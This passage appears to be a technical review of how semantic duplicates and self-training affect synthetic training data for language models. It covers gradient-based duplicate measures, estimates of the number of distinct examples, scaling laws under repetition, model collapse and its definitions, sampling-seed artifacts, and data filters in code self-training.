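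A small model may therefore learn mostly about English from the problem about Maya's apples and mostly about Chinese from its translation, while a capable model learns much the same thing from both. Kazdan and colleagues call two documents effective duplicates for a model if their gradients have a cosine similarity of at least 1 − ε, where ε is a small number the user chooses. By this definition, the same corpus can hold fewer distinct examples for a more capable model. This also means G-Vendi, which takes its gradients from a model with half a billion parameters, may count two texts as different when a larger model would treat them as alike.

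The experiment supports a weaker claim than "semantic duplicates act like copies". An exact copy has a gradient similarity of 1, and a translation can score above the baseline but still be far below 1. None of the six versions was a rewording in the same language, which is the usual kind of semantic duplicate in synthetic data. Each comparison also used a model frozen at one point in training. A more direct test would train a model on the original and measure how much less it then learns from the translation.

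### Nearest neighbours in 190 million web pages

To see how common close matches are, Kazdan and colleagues embedded about 190 million documents from the same collection with the model EmbeddingGemma-300m. They drew samples of 10,000 to 100 million documents, found each document's nearest neighbour within its sample, and averaged the cosine similarities. The cosine gap is 1 minus this similarity.

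The gap should shrink as a sample grows even if it contains no duplicates, because the space fills up. If *N* points are spread evenly through *d* dimensions, each has about 1/*N* of the volume to itself, so the distance to the nearest neighbour shrinks in proportion to *N*^(−1/*d*). The cosine gap is half the square of that distance, which gives

gap ∝ *N*^(−2/*d*)

The gap shrinks very slowly as the sample grows. In 128 dimensions, the smallest embedding size in the study, a sample ten times as large should have a gap only 3.5% smaller.

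Real texts are not spread evenly, so the researchers fitted a curve of this general shape to their smaller samples and extended it. The data followed the curve up to about a million documents. Beyond 10 million, the gap shrank much faster, so the large samples contained far more close pairs than expected from the small ones.

A small sample can easily miss such pairs. If every document in the collection had one duplicate, a sample of 100,000 would include a given document's duplicate about 0.05% of the time, while a sample of 100 million would include it 53% of the time. Finding almost no duplicates among 100,000 documents is therefore weak evidence that the other 190 million contain few.

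However, some close pairs are not duplicates, as the false matches in Li and colleagues' web data showed. Kazdan and colleagues did not label their pairs, so the bend in the curve could come partly from different pages on the same topic.

### Why the synthetic corpus departs earlier

Kazdan and colleagues repeated the study on a fully synthetic corpus, the 44 million web pages that Nguyen and colleagues rewrote with a language model. This time the gap departed from the expected curve at a sample size about ten times smaller. They conclude that synthetic data "scales poorly with respect to semantic diversity". Using word counts, Nguyen and colleagues also found less variety in the rewrites than in raw web text, though only in phrasing.

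The rewriting is a plausible cause. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct rewrote every page using the same prompt. Nguyen and colleagues found that the rewrites least like their originals often came from short pages with little information, or from pages of loosely related items such as product listings, where the model had to supply more of the content. Two nearly empty pages about back pain could both become the model's standard article on the subject. The pipeline deduplicated the pages before rewriting them, when these two would still have looked different from each other.

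But the corpora being compared differ in more than who wrote them. The rewritten pages came from a different web collection, and Nguyen and colleagues kept only the 10% of rewrites that scored highest on a quality classifier, which they had trained to favour text resembling synthetic instruction data and posts from a forum for simple explanations. Such a filter could narrow the range of content regardless of who wrote it. Embedding the original versions of the same 44 million pages would help to separate these causes. If the originals left the curve just as early, the rewriting would not be the cause.

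Corpus size may also matter, because the web collection is 4.3 times as large as the synthetic one. If every document in both had exactly one duplicate, the collections would be equally redundant, but the synthetic curve would reach the same share of matched documents at a sample size 4.3 times smaller. That would leave a factor of only about 2.3 attributable to other differences.

The embedding could be another cause. If EmbeddingGemma is sensitive to the tidy style that the rewrites share, it will place them closer together. This should mostly lower the gap at every sample size, but it could also move the point where the curve bends. The main comparison used a single family of embeddings, so repeating it with a second embedding model, preferably one less sensitive to style, would be a useful check.

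Text with less variety can still be worth adding. Nguyen and colleagues trained models with one billion parameters and scored them on 22 tasks, where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. Models scored 0.270 with rewrites alone, 0.289 with filtered web text alone and 0.299 with both. Filtering twice as much raw web text gave 0.294. For models with seven billion parameters, adding the rewrites raised the score from 0.420 to 0.445. Part of the gain may come from repeating each document less often, because the data doubled while the training budget stayed the same.

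### From average similarity to a number

The same nearest-neighbour similarities can give an estimate of the effective number of distinct examples. Suppose that a corpus holds *K* equally common contents, each in many surface forms, and that a developer samples *N* documents. Any other document in the sample duplicates a given one with probability 1/*K*. The probability that none of the other *N* − 1 does is (1 − 1/*K*)^(*N* − 1), or about e^(−(*N* − 1)/*K*). The share *q* of sampled documents with at least one duplicate in the sample is therefore

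*q* ≈ 1 − e^(−(*N* − 1)/*K*)

and solving for *K* gives

*K* ≈ (*N* − 1) / (−ln(1 − *q*))

The developer can't observe *q* directly but can infer it from the average nearest-neighbour similarity, *m*. A document without a duplicate has a nearest neighbour at some background level of similarity, *m*₀. A document with a duplicate has one at a higher level, *m*₁. The average mixes the two:

*m* = (1 − *q*)*m*₀ + *q* *m*₁, so *q* = (*m* − *m*₀) / (*m*₁ − *m*₀)

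For example, suppose 10,001 sampled documents have an average of 0.75, with a background of 0.70 and a duplicate level of 0.95. Then *q* = 0.05/0.25 = 0.2, meaning a fifth of the documents have a duplicate in the sample. Since −ln(0.8) is 0.223, *K* is 10,000/0.223, or about 44,800.

A sample can give an estimate larger than its own size because it contains so many pairs. Here, about 1,100 of the 50 million pairs match. But if the corpus held a million distinct examples, only 1% of the sampled documents would have a duplicate and the average would be 0.7025, which is hard to distinguish from a small error in the background level. The developer would need a larger sample, and would have to measure the background again at the new size because it rises as more documents fill the space.

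### Errors in the two levels

Both levels have to come from outside the sample. This table shows how the estimate depends on them when the observed average is fixed at 0.75.

| Background level | Duplicate level | Share with a duplicate | Estimated *K* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 34,800 |
| 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 44,800 |
| 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 54,800 |
| 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.13 | 71,600 |
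| 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 205,000 |

Kazdan and colleagues point out that the average alone cannot determine the duplicate level. They suggest using the same embedding model to measure it on known semantic duplicates, such as translations. For a synthetic corpus, rewordings by the model that generated the corpus would probably be better, since those are the duplicates the developer expects to find.

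The background level has a larger effect in this example, and it is harder to obtain for synthetic data. Kazdan and colleagues take it from a reference collection with almost no repeats. A developer who doesn't yet know how often a generator repeats itself has no such collection of its output. Using human web text instead would make the generator's uniform style look like duplication. If that style raises the true background from 0.70 to 0.74, a developer who uses 0.70 will report 44,800 distinct examples when the corpus holds about 205,000. Texts generated from prompts on different subjects might give a better background, although they could be less similar to each other than ordinary non-duplicates are.

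### When some examples are much more common than others

The derivation assumed that all contents are equally common. If content *i* makes up a share *w*ᵢ of the corpus, the effective number is

*K* = 1 / Σᵢ *w*ᵢ²

and the exact share of documents with a duplicate is

*q* = 1 − Σᵢ *w*ᵢ(1 − *w*ᵢ)^(*N* − 1)

The simple formula for *K* is no longer reliable. Suppose that a tenth of a corpus consists of versions of one problem and every other document is unique. Two random draws match with probability 0.1², or 0.01, so the effective number is 100. In a sample of 10,001 documents, only the versions of that problem have duplicates, so *q* is 0.1 and the formula gives about 94,900.

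Kazdan and colleagues warn that the approximation can fail in this way. If the two levels and *q* are correct, uneven data can only make the estimate of *K* too high. This matters for generated text because models repeat some ideas much more often than others. A developer can avoid the problem by estimating the share of matching pairs directly, but if true matches are rare, even a few false matches per thousand pairs would outnumber them.

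Even a correct effective number is not a literal count. With a million documents, this corpus would hold about 900,000 different problems.

### How much independent signal a corpus carries

Kazdan and colleagues combine *K* with the gradient results to estimate how many independent documents a corpus is worth to a given model. They use the gradient alignment, ρ, which is the share of the variation in gradients that comes from content rather than surface form. Two versions of a text have unrelated gradients when ρ is 0 and identical gradients when ρ is 1.

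Suppose that a model averages the gradients of *n* documents, after the average gradient of the whole corpus has been subtracted from each. If the documents are independent, the expected squared length of the result is σ²/*n*, where σ² is the expected squared length of one gradient. Duplicates push in partly the same direction, so less of their variation cancels out. Any two documents match with probability 1/*K*, and each match contributes ρσ², which raises the expected squared length to

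(σ²/*n*) × (1 + ρ(*n* − 1)/*K*)

An average over a smaller number of independent documents would have the same expected squared length. That number is the effective sample size:

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + ρ(*n* − 1)/*K*)

For a million documents with *K* = 44,800 and ρ = 0.5, the denominator is about 12.2 and the effective sample size is about 82,000. The effective sample size cannot exceed *K*/ρ, or 89,600, so generating another nine million documents of the same kind would increase it by only about 7,000. For a weaker model with ρ = 0.1, the same million documents would be equivalent to about 309,000 independent ones, and with ρ = 1, to about 43,000.

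The value 0.5 is only an illustration. The translation experiment compared whole gradients without subtracting the average gradient, so its cosine similarities are not values of ρ. The formula also assumes that documents with different content have unrelated gradients on average, but two different lessons on long division probably teach a model some of the same things.

### Training on limited pools

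Developers often plan training with scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's loss from its size, data or compute (the total amount of calculation in training). *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) notes that the widely used Chinchilla law assumes every training token is unique. If a corpus contains hidden duplicates, a developer who extrapolates from a few small models could be too optimistic about a large one.

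Kazdan and colleagues tested this with pools of 100,000 to 100 million documents. They trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on documents drawn at random from each pool, so the same document could be drawn more than once, and compared them with models trained without repeats. The smaller models followed the usual scaling even with small pools, but the larger models' loss exceeded that of models trained without repeats by an increasing margin.

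The researchers describe this increase with a correction to the scaling law:

*L* = *L*₀(1 + *a* *C*^β *K*^(−γ))

Here *C* is compute, *L*₀ is the loss at that compute without repeats, and *a*, β and γ are constants fitted to the runs. The fitted γ was close to 1, so halving the effective number of distinct examples roughly doubles the relative increase in loss. The formula's average error was 0.77% (median 0.28%) with the true pool sizes and 0.90% (median 0.24%) with sizes estimated from nearest-neighbour similarity.

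The estimator worked almost as well as knowing the answer, but under very favourable conditions. The duplicates were exact copies, so their similarity was known to be 1, and every document in a pool was equally likely to be drawn. The researchers also measured *L*₀ directly by training models without repeats, whereas a developer planning a much larger model would have to extrapolate it. Because the constants were fitted to the same set of experiments, the errors are weak evidence of how accurate the estimator would be for larger models.

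Kazdan and colleagues used exact copies as a worst case because they did not have the resources to train models large enough to recognise semantic duplicates. This leaves the two halves of their argument unconnected, since the gradient experiment suggests that large models react to rewording much as they do to copying, while the training runs measure only how copying affects small models.

It also undermines one of their explanations. Two exact copies have identical gradients in any model at a given point in training, so their alignment is 1 whatever the model's size. Semantic sensitivity that grows with scale therefore can't explain why the penalty grew with compute faster than a simpler formula allowed, although they took that faster growth as support for the idea.

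### Later work on repeated data

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, offer one. They trained models on fixed amounts of text for up to 16 epochs (passes through the data) and compared the results with models trained on fresh text for the same number of steps. The extra loss depended on

*z* = (*R* − 1) × *P* / *U*

where *R* is the number of epochs, *P* the number of parameters and *U* the number of unique tokens. In the runs by Kazdan and colleagues, the amount of training data grew with the model while each pool stayed the same size. A model ten times larger therefore repeated each document about ten times as often and had a tenth as many unique tokens per parameter. With many repeats, that multiplies *z* by about 100, without any change in how the model handles meaning.

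Chai and Xiong's other results fit this reading. When the amount of unique text was fixed, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. When unique text grew in proportion to model size, the best number barely changed. So repetition doesn't always harm larger models more, and a developer who scales up a generator's distinct output along with the model may avoid much of that harm.

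The two laws differ in how quickly the penalty grows. If a developer halves the unique text and goes from four epochs to eight, the penalty roughly doubles under the correction by Kazdan and colleagues but rises about fivefold under Chai and Xiong's formula. The experiments covered different ranges of repetition, so neither exponent is safe to use far outside its own range.

Chai and Xiong also found a problem with the idea of an effective amount of data. Of the repeated runs they could compare with a single pass over the same text, about a quarter ended with a higher loss. The effective sample size cannot account for this, because it always rises as *n* grows. A million documents with the signal of 82,000 independent ones could therefore train a worse model than 82,000 independent documents.

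In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) took nine-tenths of their training tokens from documents that appeared once and the rest from a pool repeated *R* times. Loss was highest at an intermediate *R*. A few repeats of a large pool do little harm, and a model can memorise a tiny pool without much effect on the rest of what it learns. For a model with 344 million parameters, the worst case was about 155 repeats of a pool of 4.5 million tokens, and the model did only as well as one trained without repeats on 67% of the compute.

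The corrected scaling law can't produce such a peak. In this design, the effective number of documents keeps falling as *R* rises, and it is about 9.5 times smaller at 1,550 repeats than at 155. With γ near 1, the law would predict a penalty about 9.5 times larger, but the measured loss falls again after the peak. The law may describe a corpus in which everything repeats about equally often, but a generator that overuses a few templates needs a separate check for them.

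These experiments also show that small errors in predicted loss can correspond to substantial differences in compute. On the loss curve that Chudnovsky and colleagues fitted, a 0.9% increase in loss, the average error of the corrected law, is equivalent to roughly an eighth of the compute for their largest model.

Both follow-up studies repeated exact text. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) gives some evidence on inexact copies. It measured how well a model memorised a sequence after training on altered copies of it. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, ten exact copies scored 0.90 and a single copy 0.59. The score was 0.87 with 4 tokens replaced in each copy, and 0.68 with 32 replaced, about a third of the sequence. Inexact copies therefore reinforce one another, but the study replaced tokens at random, which doesn't preserve meaning, and it measured memorisation rather than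 loss of general ability.

To measure how much semantic duplicates hurt training, a developer could train a large model three times on equal amounts of text. The first run would use ten exact copies of each document, the second ten rewordings of each, and the third ten times as many different documents. Comparing the second result with the other two would show how close a rewording comes to an exact copy for that model.

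## Tracking diversity when models train on their own output

The experiments on repeated text trained each model only once. In a self-training loop, developers train a model on its predecessor's output, then use the new model to write the next round's data. If one round loses some diversity, the next starts without it, so a small loss can grow.

### How sampling loses rare content

Repeated sampling can reduce a data set's diversity even without a neural network. Suppose a data set holds 1,000 different examples, and each round replaces it with 1,000 random draws from itself, with repeats allowed. In the first round, each draw has a 0.999 chance of missing a given example, so the chance that the example is absent from the new set is 0.999^1000, or 37%. A lost example can't return, because later rounds only copy what is left. After ten rounds, about 84% of the original examples are gone.

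The chance that two random draws from the set differ falls at a simple rate. In a new set of *n* examples, two draws land on the same item with probability 1/*n*. Otherwise they land on two items that came separately from the old set, and these differ as often as two draws from the old set did. On average, each round therefore multiplies the chance of a difference by

1 − 1/*n*

With *n* = 1,000, ten rounds lower this chance from 0.999 to 0.989, a drop of only 1%. Over the same rounds, the effective number of distinct examples falls from 1,000 to about 91.

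If rounds of pure resampling continue for long enough, a single example fills the whole set. According to Xie and Hu (2026) in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, each example's probability of doing so equals its original share. Resampling this way therefore doesn't favour common content, and it loses rare content first only because a small count is more likely to reach zero by chance.

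### Model error and the preference for likely outputs

Unlike simple resampling, a language model generalises, so it can write a problem about plums and fractions after seeing plums and fractions only separately. This can bring back some of what a sample missed. A model also makes errors that resampling does not. If it is too small or poorly trained, it may blur two kinds of problem together or give some probability to nonsense, which the next model then learns as if it were data.

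Developers also often sample in a way that favours likely outputs. Temperature *T* changes each probability *p* to *p*^(1/*T*), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a generator writes two kinds of problem, with shares of 90% and 10%, and the temperature acts directly on these shares. At *T* = 0.8, the rarer kind falls to 6.0% after one round and to 0.12% after five. Larger samples don't prevent this loss, because it comes from the sampling rule, not chance. Top-p sampling, which discards the least likely tokens until only a set share of the probability remains, can remove a rare option in one step.

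### The original warning

Shumailov and colleagues brought these effects to wide attention with *The Curse of Recursion*, a 2023 preprint that led to a 2024 article in *Nature*. They distinguished early collapse, in which a model loses information about rare content, from late collapse, in which it blends different kinds of content and its output bears little resemblance to the original data.

In the mathematical part of their evidence, they fit a normal distribution to data, draw new data from the fitted distribution, and repeat. The variance, which measures the spread of the data, shrinks to zero. Ott (2025) strengthens such results in *Context Collapse* by proving that the collapse happens with probability one unless the amount of data grows fast enough or old data stays in the set.

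In their main language experiment, they fine-tuned the small model OPT-125M on Wikipedia text and then repeatedly on its own output. Perplexity on real text rose at first but then levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. Later models mostly produced text that the first model would have given a high probability, along with some that it would never have produced. In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue that these results don't fit either of the two definitions well.

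In the loop of fitted curves, the distance from the original distribution grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this growth comes from the average, which wanders further and further away. The variance does shrink to zero, but this adds only a limited amount to the distance. A rising error is therefore not a measure of lost diversity, even in the simplest model of the process.

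### Keeping the real data

These loops discard the original data after the first round. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested what happens if developers keep it. They trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size. In one version, the new stories replaced the previous data. In the other, the researchers added them to the original stories and all earlier output, then trained a fresh model on the whole pool.

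With replacement, the loss on held-out stories rose round after round. With accumulation, it stayed level or fell, for every model size and temperature they tried. Accumulation also gives later models more data, so the researchers ran a version in which the replacement data grew at the same rate. Performance still declined, though more slowly, which suggests that keeping the old data matters and not just having more of it. (The "real" data here was itself synthetic, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories. What mattered was that it stayed fixed.)

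The resampling example shows why accumulation works. Suppose that each round adds 1,000 draws from the pool and keeps everything already in it. When the pool holds *k* batches, two random draws both come from the newest batch with probability 1/*k*², and then land on the same item with probability 1/*n*. The chance that two draws differ therefore shrinks by a factor of only

1 − 1/(*nk*²)

The sum of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on never exceeds 0.645. With *n* = 1,000, the total loss therefore never exceeds about 0.065%, and the effective number of distinct examples settles at about 608 instead of falling towards 1. No original example leaves the pool. If the data grows in the same way but is entirely replaced each round, the losses shrink only as 1/*k*. These terms add up without limit, so diversity eventually disappears, but extremely slowly.

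For fitted normal distributions, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, restate the matching result. Under accumulation, the expected variance settles at a fixed share of its original value:

α = sin(π/√*n*) / (π/√*n*)

This is 84% with 10 draws per round and 99.2% with 200.

But bounded error doesn't guarantee that diversity survives. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated their experiment with a model that generates faces, accumulation preserved major differences such as gender but not details such as glasses and accessories. The test error also rose slowly. They define collapse in terms of error that keeps getting notably worse, and by that definition accumulation avoided collapse in the language experiments and greatly slowed it for faces. Someone interested in rare content would call the result for faces a partial collapse.

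### Which assumptions divide the two sides

Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. Some define it as an increase in error on real data, but they differ on whether any increase counts or whether it must be catastrophic or unlimited. Others define it by changes in the data itself, such as vanishing variance or the disappearance of rare content. Two groups disagreed about the same graph, in which an image model's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. One group called this collapse because the error had risen, while the other said collapse had been avoided because the error had stopped rising.

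The two sides also assume different things about the data. Most results that predict complete collapse assume that each generation's output replaces all earlier data. Schaeffer and colleagues consider this unrealistic, since developers keep their old collections and add to them. Two of these four researchers also worked on the accumulation experiments, so their assessment is not independent, but the assumption is odd for pretraining. It fits better when a company fine-tunes a model on its own latest output, or when the data covers a new subject with little human text.

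It is also possible to stop the drift without keeping the real data. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that learn from one another and finds that a model trained entirely on synthetic data need not collapse if its sources are stable. For example, a fixed teacher that writes the data for every round is a stable source because its errors don't build on each other. The student can still inherit the teacher's gaps.

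Synthetic data can also make a model worse without causing collapse. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that accumulation can add so much synthetic data that the final model is worse than one trained on the real data alone. After nine rounds that each add as much synthetic data as there was real data, real examples make up a tenth of the pool. With a fixed training budget, training uses each real example a tenth as often.

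Both sides accept that models trained repeatedly on their own output can lose rare content. Schaeffer and colleagues call this a real threat, even though they reject the more dramatic predictions. Average loss is a poor way to detect this problem because rare content contributes little to it.

### When diversity scores disagree

Measuring diversity itself in each round again raises the problem of choosing a score. In *Richness Is Not Evenness*, Srivastava (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on its own output for nine generations. Srivastava measured every generation with the same sampling settings, regardless of the settings used to generate its training data, so that changes in the settings wouldn't look like changes in the model.

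At a training temperature of 1 with no tokens excluded, variety fell as rare words disappeared. A 13,000-word sample from the last generation had 24% fewer different words than one from the first. But balance improved as very common words such as "the" became less dominant, and the probability that two random words matched fell by almost half.

The result depended on the temperature used to generate the training data. Every diversity score fell at 0.7 and rose at 1.25, but the scores changed direction at different temperatures in between. The share of the most common word fell above about 0.93, while the number of different words rose only above about 1.035. Untruncated sampling at a temperature of 1, a natural choice for an experiment, is in the range where some scores show diversity rising and others show it falling.

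Pure resampling can't explain this pattern, since it makes matches more likely on average. The model must be adding errors that flatten its word frequencies. Fine-tuning on human text could produce the same combination while improving the model's predictions, so the pattern doesn't necessarily indicate damage. The scores also count words, not meanings. Still, the effective number of distinct examples is also based on matching pairs, so it could rise while rare problems disappear. A developer should track a count of rare types alongside it.

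Sentence-level scores can also be misleading for a different reason. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) ran self-training loops with eight models of 1 to 4 billion parameters and traced a very fast loss of diversity to the random numbers used in sampling.

In each round, a model continued 4,200 text openings, a filter kept 2,100 of the continuations, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on those. They sampled with the popular software vLLM, which draws a random number for every token in the vocabulary at each step and picks the token with the highest ratio of probability to random number. A seed, the starting value for the random number generator, makes the draws repeatable. If a developer gives one seed to a whole batch, all the texts get the same draws at each step, so when a token's random number is tiny, the sampler picks that token in many unrelated texts.

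Fine-tuning then makes that token more likely, and reusing the seed in the next round favours it again. With StableLM-2-1.6B, the proportion of distinct four-word sequences fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in three rounds. By then, one phrase appeared in nearly every text. The proportion ended at 0.95 when the researchers changed the shared seed each round, and stayed at 0.999 when they used a separate seed for each text.

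Seven of the models lost diversity this way, so some published signs of collapse may come from a software setting. Liu and Han found evidence of a shared seed in the released data of one peer-reviewed collapse study. Shared seeds don't explain every reported collapse, since many other experiments sample differently. But a developer who sees a sudden loss of diversity should check the seeds before blaming the training data.

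With separate seeds, five of the eight models changed slowly. The other three became incoherent within three rounds but still had high diversity scores, as strings of random letters would. The breakdown was visible in perplexity and in how far the average embedding had moved since the start.

But perplexity can't replace a diversity score. In *Chasing Shadows* (2025), Evertz, Risse and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, a small programming model, on 50,000 Python examples. They then trained ten generations of models, each on the output of the one before, and used the first fine-tuned model to measure the perplexity of each generation's programs. The average and variance of perplexity both rose.

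The researchers reasonably read this as growing instability, but it doesn't show that the programs became more alike. A model that narrowed to a few familiar templates would write code that was easy for the first model to predict, so perplexity would fall. The later programs may have been broken, unusual or both, but nobody ran them or counted how many different things they did.

### Changes in meaning

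Few studies track semantic diversity through several rounds of training, and their results conflict. Schaffelder and Gatt cite earlier work in which repeated self-training reduced the diversity of words and sentence structures more than semantic diversity. *Semantic Voting* (2025), in which a model trains on its own best answers to open-ended tasks, reports that semantic diversity generally fell more than word diversity, especially in translation.

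*Semantic Voting* measured lexical diversity as the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words, and semantic diversity as how far the embeddings spread around their average. The two measures use different scales, so a 10% drop in one doesn't represent the same loss of diversity as a 10% drop in the other.

*R-Diverse* (2026) examines a training loop in which one model, the Challenger, writes questions and another, the Solver, learns by answering them. In existing systems of this kind, the Solver improves at first and then gets worse. *R-Diverse* attributes this partly to questions that look different but need nearly the same reasoning, such as when a question about Maya's apples is changed to one about Omar's pencils.

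Another cause is that these systems compare questions only within the current batch, so the Challenger can return to the patterns of an earlier round without lowering measured diversity. *R-Diverse* keeps a memory of earlier questions and compares the skills that questions require. Across ten benchmarks, its gains lasted for more rounds than those of previous methods. A developer who audits a loop should likewise pool the data from all rounds before looking for duplicates.

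### Reinforcement learning on a model's own solutions

Many reasoning models train on their own output in a less obvious way, through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model makes several attempts at a problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The checker is fixed, so the model can't simply drift into error, but it is still learning from solutions it generated.

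*Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (Li, Galhotra and Cardie, 2026) shows that training a model on its own output can suppress solution types that are just as correct as the ones that survive. Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra 95% of the time and by drawing a diagram 5% of the time, and both methods always work. There is a 66% chance that none of eight attempts will use a diagram. If training then reinforces the algebraic solutions, the diagram becomes even less likely to appear next time. The reward doesn't correct this, because a correct algebraic solution earns full marks.

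As with resampling, a lost solution type rarely returns. To prevent this, the researchers store varied solutions from the original model and bring them back into training when the model starts to produce them less often. On six mathematics benchmarks, this gave a better balance of accuracy and diversity than existing methods. It works much like keeping real data in the pool, except that the fixed source is an earlier version of the model.

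*The Choice of Divergence* (2025) preserves the original model's solutions by changing the penalty for moving away from that model. Suppose the original model uses two solutions with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the new model uses them with probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001. The usual penalty, which averages over the new model's outputs, is 0.10 and would barely rise if the second solution vanished. The forward version, which averages over the original model's outputs, is 0.37 and grows without limit as the second solution disappears, so it strongly penalizes losing that solution.

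A count of solution types also may not show how the model lost them. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) distinguishes a model that never starts a valid approach from one that starts it and then makes a mistake. A developer can tell them apart by giving the model the opening of a diagram solution. If the model finishes it correctly, it still has the skill, and different prompts may elicit it.

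### A code study with fixed filters and self-filters

A checker doesn't prevent narrowing, so the choice of filter matters. A fixed filter applies a rule that doesn't depend on the generating model, such as whether a program compiles. A self-filter uses the model's own scores. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, June 2026) compares the two in four programming models.

In each of five rounds, a model wrote programs, a filter selected 5,000 of them, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on these. One fixed filter required programs to compile, and another rejected short or repetitive ones. One self-filter kept the quarter of programs with the lowest perplexity, and the other kept the quarter for which the model most favoured the label "good" over "bad".

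The table shows the percentage of problems solved on HumanEval+ (164 tasks) and MBPP+. For each model, it includes the fixed filter and the self-filter with the best final HumanEval+ scores.

| Model and test | Start | No filter | Fixed filter | Self-filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder, HumanEval+ | 17.1 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 10.4 |
| StarCoder2-3B, HumanEval+ | 27.4 | 10.4 | 9.2 | 12.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, HumanEval+ | 37.2 | 4.3 | 9.8 | 12.2 |
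| Code Llama-7B, HumanEval+ | 28.7 | 13.4 | 17.1 | 13.4 |
| SantaCoder, MBPP+ | 29.4 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 5.8 |
| StarCoder2-3B, MBPP+ | 49.2 | 17.2 | 9.8 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, MBPP+ | 58.2 | 8.2 | 12.7 | 7.1 |
| Code Llama-7B, MBPP+ | 38.8 | 21.4 | 9.0 | 17.5 |

Every model ended well below its starting score, regardless of the filter. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the compile check raised the share of runnable programs in the fifth round's training data from 33% to 90%, but the model's score still fell.

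"Runnable" is also a generous term, because in a closely matching analysis in the paper's appendix, a program passes even if it stops because a library is missing. When missing libraries count as failures, only 4.0% of the unfiltered programs ran after five rounds, compared with 11.4% of the filtered ones after ten. Most of the apparent improvement comes from programs that failed on an import before the rest of their code could run.

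Song and colleagues conclude that stable self-training needs checks from outside the model, but their final scores don't clearly support this. A self-filter gave the best HumanEval+ result for three of the four models, and two models did best on MBPP+ with no filter.

The differences are also too small to establish a ranking. In those three cases, the self-filter beat the next-best option by only three or four problems out of 164. The paper describes 200 attempts per problem, but the HumanEval+ scores it lists all correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 164, as they would if each problem was attempted only once. In that case, chance alone would typically move a score near 10% by more than 2 points. The ranking also depends on which round is compared, since SantaCoder's winning self-filter had the lowest score of all five methods after round four.

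The filters also differ in how selective they are. The self-filters kept the best 5,000 of 20,000 programs, while the compile check for Qwen2.5-Coder needed only about 5,600 to find 5,000 that passed. Any advantage of the self-filters could come from this difference. A fairer test would keep the best quarter by a fixed standard, such as the share of unit tests passed.

It is unclear how much of the decline comes from repetition. With no filter, SantaCoder fell from 17.1% to 9.2% in the first round, about four-fifths of its total loss. Fine-tuning on 5,000 human-written programs with the same settings might also have lowered its score, but the study did not test this. In a separate test, a model with a filter kept 25% of its starting score, and adding 5% fresh, verified outside examples lowered this to 18%.

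### What the theory says about filters

Song and colleagues describe a filter by the probability *r* with which it accepts an example. An example's share *p* then becomes

*p* × *r* / (average *r*)

If a self-filter gives everything the model writes the same score, *r* cancels out and the filter changes nothing. The self-filters in the experiment, however, always kept the top quarter, so they never accepted everything equally.

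The same formula shows why a compile check can't restore diversity. It sets *r* to 1 for every program that compiles, so the accepted programs keep their relative shares. If a model writes one template nine times as often as another and both compile, the filtered data has the same ratio.

The study measured correctness, not diversity. Its claim that self-training narrows the range of programs is based on a proposition about covariance, which describes how far a set of embeddings spreads in each direction. The study assumes that each round changes the covariance Σ to *A*Σ*A*ᵀ, where *A* is a fixed matrix, and argues that the direction *A* stretches most will come to dominate.

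The proof in the main text doesn't work for every *A*. Any matrix can be written as *USV*ᵀ, where *S* contains the amounts of stretching and *U* and *V* contain the directions after and before it. The proposition uses *A*ᵗ = *US*ᵗ*V*ᵀ, which generally requires *U* and *V* to match, so that each round stretches the same directions again. As a counterexample, the matrix with rows (0, 2) and (1, 0) stretches one direction by 2 and another by 1, and swaps them. Two rounds stretch both directions by 2, so neither dominates, but the formula gives a 16-fold difference in variance.

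The paper's appendix gives a valid version for symmetric matrices and a starting covariance with the same directions. But this version mostly assumes that training stretches the same directions every time, which is what needs to be shown. A developer could test this by embedding the programs from each round and checking whether the same directions keep stretching.

### Selection towards a partial reference set

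Filters that rank examples by closeness to a target can do more harm than filters that only remove invalid ones. Qiao and colleagues consider a hospital that compares synthetic records with those of its own patients. Those patients represent only part of the population, so a realistic record of a rare disease may look like an error because the hospital has never treated a case.

They prove that this kind of selection can destroy diversity even when all earlier data stays in the pool. The proof assumes normal distributions and a score that is highest at a single target. For example, if the target is at the centre of the data and the filter keeps the nearest half of the generated values, those values have only 14% of the variance of the full set.

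If each round's selection joins the pool as an equal batch, the pool's variance falls to 57% of its original value after one round, 14% after ten and about 2% after a hundred. Accumulation protected the pool against sampling error because the damage from batch *k* was proportional to 1/*k*², which adds up to a finite total. A biased filter pulls every new batch inwards by the same proportion, so the damage is proportional to 1/*k*, which adds up without limit. The variance therefore declines as a power law.

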